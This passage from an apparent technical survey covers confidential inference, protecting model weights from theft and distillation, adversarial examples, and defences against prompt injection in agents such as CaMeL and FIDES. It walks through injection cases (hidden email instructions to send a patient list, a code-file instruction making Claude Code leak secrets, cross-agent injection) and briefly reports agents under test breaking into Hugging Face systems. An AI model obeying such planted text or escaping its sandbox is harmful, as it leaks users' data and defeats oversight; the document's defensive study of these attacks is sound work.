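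To multiply two secret-shared numbers, the parties need random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose they hold shares of the secret numbers 6 and 7, and of the random numbers 2 and 4 and their product, 8. Neither party knows any of these five numbers.

1. The parties reveal the differences 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 4 = 3. These say nothing about 6 and 7, because 2 and 4 were random.
2. They compute shares of 8 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3, which is 42, the product of 6 and 7.

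Each multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages, although one exchange can cover many multiplications. Functions such as softmax need several exchanges in a row. If a protocol needed 50 exchanges per layer and each took 20 milliseconds, network delays alone would total 32 seconds for a 32-layer model.

Fan and colleagues report that the PUMA system extended this approach to LLaMA-7B and that BumbleBee reduced the traffic needed for matrix products and activations. Park and colleagues also cite Mosformer, a newer three-party system that protects against malicious parties.

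*Inference*, documentation from Zama, a company that sells homomorphic encryption software, describes a hybrid design in which the server computes matrix products on encrypted data and the client does everything else. Because the client takes part throughout, the two exchange about 18 megabytes per token for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. A note of 128 tokens would need 2.3 gigabytes, and 1,000 notes would occupy a 100-megabit-per-second connection for about 51 hours. The client also sees the input and output of each matrix product, so after enough queries it could solve for the weights. The design therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

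Yu and colleagues point out that multi-party systems either send a lot of data or rely on an additional party that does not collude with the others. If a hospital holds one of the shares of a patient's record itself, nobody can reconstruct the record without the hospital's help, but the hospital has to stay online and do part of the work. If it leaves the work to two outside companies, they can combine their shares and read everything.

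### What encryption leaves exposed

Most of these systems assume an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server can change an answer without being able to read it. In the toy scheme, adding 10 to the second number turns (42, 55) into (42, 65), which decrypts to 6 instead of 5. The server could also run a cheaper model than the one the hospital paid for. Detecting this takes a separate proof that the server computed the answer correctly.

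The server also holds the weights in readable form. This is not a problem if the model's owner runs the server, but if the hospitals host their own model with a cloud company, the company's staff can copy the model. Encrypting the weights too would make every matrix product slower, because both inputs would be encrypted.

Some facts about the query remain visible too. Fan and colleagues treat the length of the text as public, and Kanpak and Unat fix the number of generated tokens in advance. Many applications also search a collection of documents before the model answers. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found no design that keeps this process confidential from query to answer.

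With CKKS, sharing a decrypted result can expose the secret key, because the result still contains the error that protects the key. Suppose the hospital decrypts (42, 55) and tells the server that the exact result was 5.2. The server knows that the hidden value was 52, so 42 times the key must equal 55 − 52 = 3 modulo 97. The only solution is 7, the secret key, which decrypts every other record the hospital has sent.

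Kanpak and Unat rule out this attack by assuming that the client never returns a decrypted result to the server. A hospital could accidentally break that assumption, for instance by saving a risk score with all its decimal places in a database run by the same cloud company. The hospital should keep exact results to itself and add enough fresh random noise to any result it has to share.

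## Protecting the weights from theft and copying

Encrypted inference hides a hospital's queries, but the server usually still holds the weights in readable form, so an intruder can copy them and run the exact model without the owner's restrictions. A competitor can also make an imitation without breaking in, by sending the model many queries and training another model on the answers. An ordinary customer account may be enough to do this.

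### Who might steal the file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), examines theft from companies that build the most capable models. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins. It focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens costs an estimated half a cent or less.

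The report defines five security levels. Each is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one below it, and includes all the controls of the lower levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker | Largest operation in this class | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights, access logs |
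| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Restricted programs for using the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, TEEs |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated network |

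Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate but start with access to the system. SL2 doesn't cover them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The levels are not a certification scheme, so a company that claims to meet SL3 is assessing itself. The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

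### Encryption, keys and access

RAND's benchmarks call for at least 128-bit encryption of stored weights at SL1 and 256-bit encryption at SL2. They also require encryption whenever weights cross an untrusted network. Encrypting stored weights protects them if a disk is stolen, but a thief who also obtains the 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long, can decrypt a terabyte of weights.

Companies often keep encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a key on request without revealing it. An HSM is of little help if an intruder with a stolen login can use it to decrypt the weights. At RAND's security level 3 (SL3), the machines that hold weights or keys must not run less secure applications or serve other organisations. At SL5, the company must not keep a backup method for recovering keys, so losing a key means losing that copy of the model. RAND also recommends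 developing HSM-like devices for machine learning, which could let staff use the weights without reading them.

From SL3 onwards, staff can use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, such as a program that accepts text and returns text. A program that returns a single weight would be unsafe, because an employee could run it once for every weight. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a machine with limited output, or work in a room with no outside connections and no personal devices. RAND would limit the first kind of access to 100 people and the second to 50, and allow only 20 to make copies. Some experts wanted much lower limits, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Many common tools for debugging and studying models would also have to change, because they read the weights directly.

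### How long a leak would take

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief who has defeated the other controls. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out at most 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 111 bytes per second. The table shows how long copying models of different sizes would take at that rate.

| Model | File size | Time to copy the file | Time at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
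| Hospitals' model, 10 million weights of 4 bytes | 40 MB | 100 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 8 billion weights of 2 bytes | 16 GB | 4.6 years | 14 months |
| 70 billion weights of 2 bytes | 140 GB | 40 years | 10 years |
| 1 trillion weights of 2 bytes | 2 TB | 570 years | 143 years |

The last column matters because a model often still works well when its weights are rounded to 4 bits. Part of a model may also be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief needs to copy at most a tenth of the file.

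The limit must also cover all accounts combined. RAND suggests that researchers could each receive a quota of 1 gigabyte per month, with at most 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could copy 60% of a 1-terabyte model in a year and all of it in 20 months, far above the total of 1% that the same report gives as an example.

At SL4, the limit applies to every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers, and RAND suggests capping the total at 5% of the file per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is about 3,200 bytes per second. If a token takes up 4 bytes, the whole installation could produce about 800 tokens per second, enough to serve 16 people at 50 tokens per second each. The company could build more installations, but each would hold another copy of the weights. This helps explain why the experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful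 and compatible with normal work, while others considered them both ineffective and very disruptive.

Output limits are no use for the hospitals' model, so the hospitals have to rely on controlling access. One percent of 40 megabytes is 400 kilobytes, so a year's allowance would run out in an hour at the rate in the first example.

### Approval and protected hardware

Two-person approval makes it harder for one dishonest employee to weaken these controls. At SL3, at least two people must approve every change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. At SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Without this delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

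Encryption in storage doesn't protect weights while the model is running. At SL4, RAND therefore requires the company to decrypt them only inside a TEE that withstands physical attacks, never releases the key, and runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The GPUs available in 2024 did not meet the requirement to withstand physical attacks, and the TEE.fail attack later showed that Intel's and AMD's server processors do not meet it either. Companies with their own data centres can partly compensate with guards and a ban on personal devices, both of which SL4 also requires. Companies that rent machines have to rely on the cloud provider's guards.

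### How far laboratories have got

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. It said that existing products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach that level. More than 50 people from AI laboratories, chip companies, data centres and national security are working on a technical plan, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology.

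Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first set of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. The June version contains 43 controls and aims to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare.

Laboratories publish little that lets outsiders judge their progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company began two ambitious research projects in April, but it withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic also doubts that isolated networks, on which SL5 depends, will be feasible within one to two years. The roadmap's goals are public targets, which Anthropic's policy describes as "not hard commitments". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that policy, says that the company's security must now cover insiders and that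 its recommendations for the industry refer to SL4.

Another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3. It cites a reported incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is different from having its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can undermine access controls.

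Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the methods used to create them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an employee can reveal a valuable training technique in a short conversation, which no limit on outgoing data would stop.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction works best on simple models. Suppose a hospital's risk score multiplies each of 100 measurements by a weight and adds the results to a constant. An attacker who enters zero for every measurement receives the constant. The attacker can then find each weight by setting that measurement to 1 and the others to 0, and so recover the whole model with 101 queries.

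A neural network has many layers, and its answers don't reveal individual weights so directly. The last layer of a language model is an exception. It turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has two numbers, a and b, and the model gives four tokens the scores a, b, a + b and a − b. Three queries might return these scores:

- (2, 1, 3, 1)
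- (0, 1, 1, −1)
- (4, 3, 7, 1)

The third answer is twice the first plus the second. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the internal list has two numbers. The attacker can also work out the last layer's weights, but can't tell which of many equivalent versions the model uses. For example, doubling a internally and halving its weights would produce the same scores.

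In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on commercial models. For less than $20, they recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that their internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. They also found the length of the list in gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that nobody has extended the attack to deeper layers because the model's outputs don't provide the necessary information.

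An attacker who wants a working model can use distillation instead, which means training a new model to imitate another model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation can also be a cheap way to copy a competitor's product. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The answers needed for training cost about $88 and $68, and the whole project cost less than $300. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because both it and the copy were based on BERT. The paper therefore recommends building commercial models from a starting point that outsiders can't guess.

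### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its Claude models. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many requests concerned programming and the use of software tools, and some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is useful training material. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

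These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but it has not published the underlying records. It also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly when its article appeared. The post doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved the laboratories' models, so the number of exchanges shows only the scale of the alleged copying.

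### Defences against copying

Rate limits, which RAND includes from SL3, slow down a single account but do much less against copying spread across thousands of accounts. In the alleged campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary user could reach in a few months.

Account checks make it more expensive to create networks of fraudulent accounts for copying a model. Anthropic has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types it says fraudsters exploited most often. However, it describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one. It says one of these resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

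The provider can also look for similar requests across many accounts, and Anthropic says it has built tools to do this. The company says it detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was under way, but doesn't say whether it used these tools. It gives no figures for how many campaigns it misses or how many honest customers it wrongly suspects, so outsiders can't yet judge how well this defence works.

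Less detailed outputs work well against some attacks. The attack by Carlini and colleagues relies on token scores, so hiding the scores or adding noise to them makes the attack harder. Rounding the hospital's risk score to a whole percent would hide small differences between answers. Distillation can still succeed, because it needs only the text that customers pay for. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without harming customers, but it has not reported results.

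Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner recognise a stolen copy. To add a watermark, the hospitals could train their model to give preset answers to 30 secret, meaningless records. If an unrelated model is equally likely to rate each record high or low, its chance of matching all 30 answers is about one in a billion. The watermark works like a backdoor, so it may survive further training but gradually weaken. A distilled copy may never learn the watermark, because the thief is unlikely to query the secret records.

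A provider can watermark text by making a language model slightly more likely to pick tokens from a secret half of the vocabulary that depends on the previous token. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 from the secret halves, and 600 would be very unlikely by chance. A model trained on many watermarked answers may pick up the same bias, although paraphrasing the answers or mixing in other text would weaken it.

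Fingerprinting requires no change to the model. The owner looks for unusual behaviour that an independently trained model would be unlikely to share. The pattern in the last layer's scores could serve as a fingerprint if the owner can see the suspect model's scores, but a thief who retrains that layer could disguise the pattern. RAND's benchmarks, which focus on preventing theft, include neither watermarks nor fingerprints.

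### When every participant receives the model

Federated learning conflicts with most of these controls, because the server sends the weights to every participant in every round. The 20 hospitals download 2,000 copies over 100 rounds, and any of them can keep one. An outside thief needs to break into only one hospital. If each hospital has an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is about 18%. A thief with a copy can also search it for memorised patient data with no limit on queries.

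Fine-tuning with small adapters doesn't prevent participants from copying the weights. Hospitals send much smaller updates, but they still need the original weights to calculate them. A company that lets 20 hospitals fine-tune its language model this way therefore gives each of them a copy of the full model.

One remedy is to put a TEE in each hospital. The owner releases the weights only to an approved program, which trains on local records and returns an encrypted update. The hospital's staff can't read the weights, but they have physical access to the machine, which makes an attack like TEE.fail possible. Putting the TEEs in an independent data centre would avoid this, as long as the data centre's staff are trustworthy. But the hospitals would then have to upload their encrypted records, and a failure of the TEE's protection could expose the records as well as the weights.

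The owner could also encrypt the weights homomorphically and let the hospitals calculate updates without decrypting them. This protects the model even from someone with full control of a hospital's computers, as long as the decryption key stays elsewhere. But encrypted inference is already very slow and training requires even more calculation, so the method is realistic only for very small models. Encrypting only the updates, as in the earlier CKKS design, hides the model from the server but not from the hospitals, which decrypt it.

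A contract is much cheaper. It can forbid sharing, require each hospital to delete old copies and report break-ins, and let the others inspect its security. It can't stop a thief, and it is difficult to prove which hospital leaked a copy when all the copies are identical. To protect themselves from a malicious server, the hospitals check that they all received the same model. Giving each one a differently watermarked copy during training would conflict with that check. The institute could give out individually marked copies once training is complete, but these marks would not trace a copy taken earlier.

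If 20 hospitals jointly own a model, a contract, strict access controls and differential privacy are probably enough, because each hospital is entitled to the model. A company with a valuable language model has more to lose and should keep the weights out of the hospitals, for example by training in TEEs at an independent data centre. Hospitals that can query the finished model could still try to distil it, so the company would also need a contract and monitoring.

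## Designing the model and application to withstand hostile inputs

Encryption and protected hardware keep outsiders from reading or altering a system, but an authorised user or an ordinary document can still mislead the model. For example, an assistant that handles only encrypted email can follow an instruction hidden in a message.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. The alteration can work even when a person would hardly notice it, because the effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers all the others by 0.03 moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Random changes of the same size would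 mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

To attack a neural network that processes images, an attacker calculates how the error changes with each pixel's value, changes the values slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. The attacker needs the network's weights or a similar model to practise on.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful practical defence. During training, the program alters inputs to fool the model and adds them, with their correct labels, to the training data. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that producing a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network.

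RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to withstand hostile inputs, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the attacks may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network with adversarial training classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack in the mildest test and 11% in the hardest. The top-ranked model is a much larger network with 94 layers, so a small network's score understates what adversarial training can achieve.

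A good score means only that the attacks used in the test failed. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked effective when published.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the model chooses most often. Cohen and colleagues prove that this answer stays the same for any change to the input with a norm below

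R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the model outputs the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker within this limit could change 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness levels each without changing the model's output.

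The guarantee holds because changing the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. In the example, a change with a norm of 0.3 can reduce the winning class's probability from 90% to 75% at worst. A change with a norm of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where the other class could be equally likely.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the system has to estimate them by running the model on many noisy copies of the input. Even if the model chose the same class for all 1,000 copies, the system could be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that guarantees a radius of about 1.23. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

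| Guaranteed radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These are Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The guarantee covers only small numerical changes, so it could protect a hospital's scans from faint alterations but not from a swapped scan or a falsified diagnosis code. It also doesn't apply to a language model that reads email, because an attacker can add whole sentences.

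### Instructions and data in one channel

Databases have a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and sending the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what should follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary within that sequence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and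 its advice to concentrate on reducing the damage.

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority, mark untrusted text with special symbols, or use a filter to look for hidden commands. These measures stop many simple attacks. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken many of the published filters and similar measures by adapting their attacks to each defence. Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what the model can do when that happens.

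### Limiting what the model can do

The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, file search or a web browser. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown app. The model may request any action, but ordinary software outside it checks every request against a security policy and blocks any that violate the policy. The policy should give the agent only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. An assistant that answers questions about a doctor's schedule needs to read the calendar but not to send email. A hostile calendar entry could then make it give a wrong answer, but not leak a patient's record.

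The paper examines eleven real attacks on commercial agents. In all of them, information reached somewhere it did not belong, and six also exploited unnecessary privileges. One attack affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had exempted one such command that seemed harmless, but an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use it to leak passwords and other secrets.

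*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if it is in the user's request |
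| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
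| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

Restricting the format of the information also helps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor. Requiring the model to enter the symptoms in a form with fixed options keeps out injected instructions, but it also prevents the model from reporting any symptom that the form's designers did not foresee.

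All six designs make an agent less flexible. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably secure with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

### A hostile email in CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses the code-then-execute design and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

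Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to send Dr Lee the document she requested in her latest email. That email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, which contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the patient list to an outside address.

1. The planning model sees only the doctor's request. It writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the name of the document, finds the document and sends it to Dr Lee's address in the hospital directory.
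2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of a document.
4. The interpreter records that this name came from the email and that the choice of document therefore depends on untrusted text.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the security policy, which might require that Dr Lee has permission to read the document.

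The hidden text cannot add a second email, because the program contains only one command to send and the planning model never reads the message. This protection is called control-flow integrity. However, the hidden text could make the quarantined model return "patient list" as the name of the document. The program would then try to send the list to Dr Lee, and only the policy could block that email.

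If the program took the recipient's address from the email instead of the directory, the attacker could supply the address too. The hospital would also need a policy that rejects addresses from untrusted text or requires the doctor to confirm them.

The interpreter's tracking can miss the influence of untrusted data on a value. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions chest pain. If the email doesn't mention it, the value stays at "no" and the interpreter may still label it as trusted, although the email determined the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this flaw.

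### Security and lost usefulness

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these systems, has 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as CaMeL reduce the share of tasks an agent completes by up to 30%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and tested five models without any security policies. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Many tasks failed because the agent had to read the data to discover that it needed another step, and by then it could no longer change the program.

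Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Newer models may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a public competition in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote this study, so an independent test would be valuable.

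Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. For example, one agent summarises a database that contains a planted instruction, then writes to a second agent, "Send this summary to Julie," followed by the summary. The second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and may obey it. The system is therefore insecure even though each agent is secure on its own. The proposed solution sends instructions and data to the second agent separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack in the test succeeded against this version, but its completion rate on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of ordinary CaMeL.

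### Agents that use a screen

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it can't know in advance which windows and buttons will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possibilities. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

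An attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so an agent whose plan included closing such notices could click on the advertisement. A policy does little to prevent this, because whether a click is dangerous depends on what is under the pointer.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) writes a new short plan for each step instead of one plan for the whole task, and commits to it before accessing untrusted content. It completed 53.55% of 400 tasks on simulated websites, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of CaMeL. The test involved no attacks, so it shows only that the agent remains useful. Its security claim is based on a proof about an idealised version of the system.

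In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the user lists trusted websites and email contacts in advance. The system hides content from anyone else from the planning model and marks downloaded files as untrusted. The list is easy to understand but offers little protection if an attacker takes over a trusted contact's account.

### Labels and human approval

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which attaches labels to data and carries out a tool call only if the labels satisfy a policy. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another can list who may read it. If a doctor, nurse and pharmacist may read one document, and the same doctor and nurse and a laboratory technician may read another, a summary of both may go only to the doctor and nurse. FIDES plans one step at a time and can let the planning model read untrusted text, but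 the model's later decisions then count as untrusted too.

If an action fails the check, the system can ask a person to approve it. It should also ask before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or paying an invoice. But Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without thinking. Even an attentive doctor might miss an attack, because a hijacked model can hide data in an email using invisible characters.

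Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that gives the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia needed about 17 approvals and completed 59% of tasks without any, compared with 24% for the agent without labels.

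They argue that the 30% loss of usefulness reported for such defences partly results from how researchers measure it. Researchers usually compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that acts as if someone had approved everything it did. For a hospital that already requires staff to approve an assistant's actions, comparing the number of approvals is more useful.

Prudentia can also ask someone to approve a text instead of the individual actions based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, the doctor can read and approve the email once instead of answering ten requests. This is quicker, but Prudentia then treats any instruction the doctor overlooked as trusted.

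### Isolating the agent

An agent should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and tools it needs. Tools can have unexpected capabilities, so designers have to check each one. For example, a standard command for finding files can also run programs on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that only searches.

The agent should have its own account rather than use a doctor's. If its credentials for the mail server allow it only to read messages, a hijacked agent can't send any. When a task requires sending a message, the system can pass the draft to a separate sending step with its own credentials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this arrangement for programming agents, with a review before the sending step begins.

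The sandbox should have no general internet access. If the agent needs an outside service, its traffic should pass through a gateway that allows only listed addresses and that the agent cannot change or bypass. Even a listed address can be risky if it accepts files or messages from anyone, because an attacker could collect stolen data there.

The system should log every tool call, the account used, the source of the data and any approval. It should store the log where the agent can add entries but not change them. The log may contain patient data, so the hospital has to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

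*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that operators must test isolation rather than assume it works. A hospital can plant harmless test instructions in emails and files and check whether the agent can reach a forbidden address or read another department's records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises running such tests continuously, because a change to a filter, prompt or tool can open a new gap.

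### Checking models, software and data before use

An attacker can also tamper with a system's components, including its model files. Many developers have stored models in Python's pickle format, but a pickle file can run commands when a program loads it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of their layout. The hospitals should accept only formats like safetensors and convert any other file inside a sandbox.

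A digital signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. The supplier computes a hash of the file and signs the hash, and the hospital checks the signature with a public key obtained separately. If an attacker replaces the file on the download server, the check fails. But the check still passes if the model already contained a backdoor when the supplier signed it.

The same applies to software packages. The hospitals can keep a list of approved packages, with the exact version and hash of each, and install nothing else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that isolating a programming agent isn't enough, because a hijacked agent can mention a malicious package in its code, and a programmer may then install it when the program fails to run. An approved list would also keep the programmer from installing it.

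Each hospital should record where its training data came from, who changed it and which version it used in each training run. If a hospital discovers that a clerk falsified diagnoses in March, the institute can identify every model trained on those records and retrain them on the last version of the data from before the change.

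## Proving which model and which computation were used

People will believe records of models and training data only if they trust whoever keeps them. A hospital that buys answers from a company's model sees only the text it returns. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that the company could run a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises, skip some of a customer's data during fine-tuning, or omit a promised privacy step. A regulator can't easily tell whether the model it tested is the one the company now serves. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, developers and governments may also want to show one another that they have restricted high-risk AI work.

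A company usually wants to provide evidence of which model and computation it used without revealing its weights or data. It can use signed statements from hardware, public logs of its software, or zero-knowledge proofs. An auditor with access to the model can also rerun some of the computation.

### Signed statements from hardware

Ordinary attestation identifies the program that a TEE has loaded, but not the data it read or the model it produced. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend attestation to such facts, which they call properties. Suppose the institute wants to show a regulator that it fine-tuned a language model on an approved set of notes:

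1. The institute's machine receives a request that names the operation and the inputs and contains a fresh random number.
2. A program in a confidential virtual machine reads the original model, the training settings and the notes, and hashes each of them.
3. The program fine-tunes the model on a GPU in confidential mode and hashes the result.
4. It adds the operation, the random number and the hashes to the processor's report, together with the GPU's attestation. Intel's signing software then signs the report.
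5. The regulator checks the signature and the random number, compares the program and GPU with reference values, and compares the hash of the notes with that of the approved set.

The regulator sees neither the notes nor the weights. A later statement about an answer can contain the same model hash, which links the answer to the notes.

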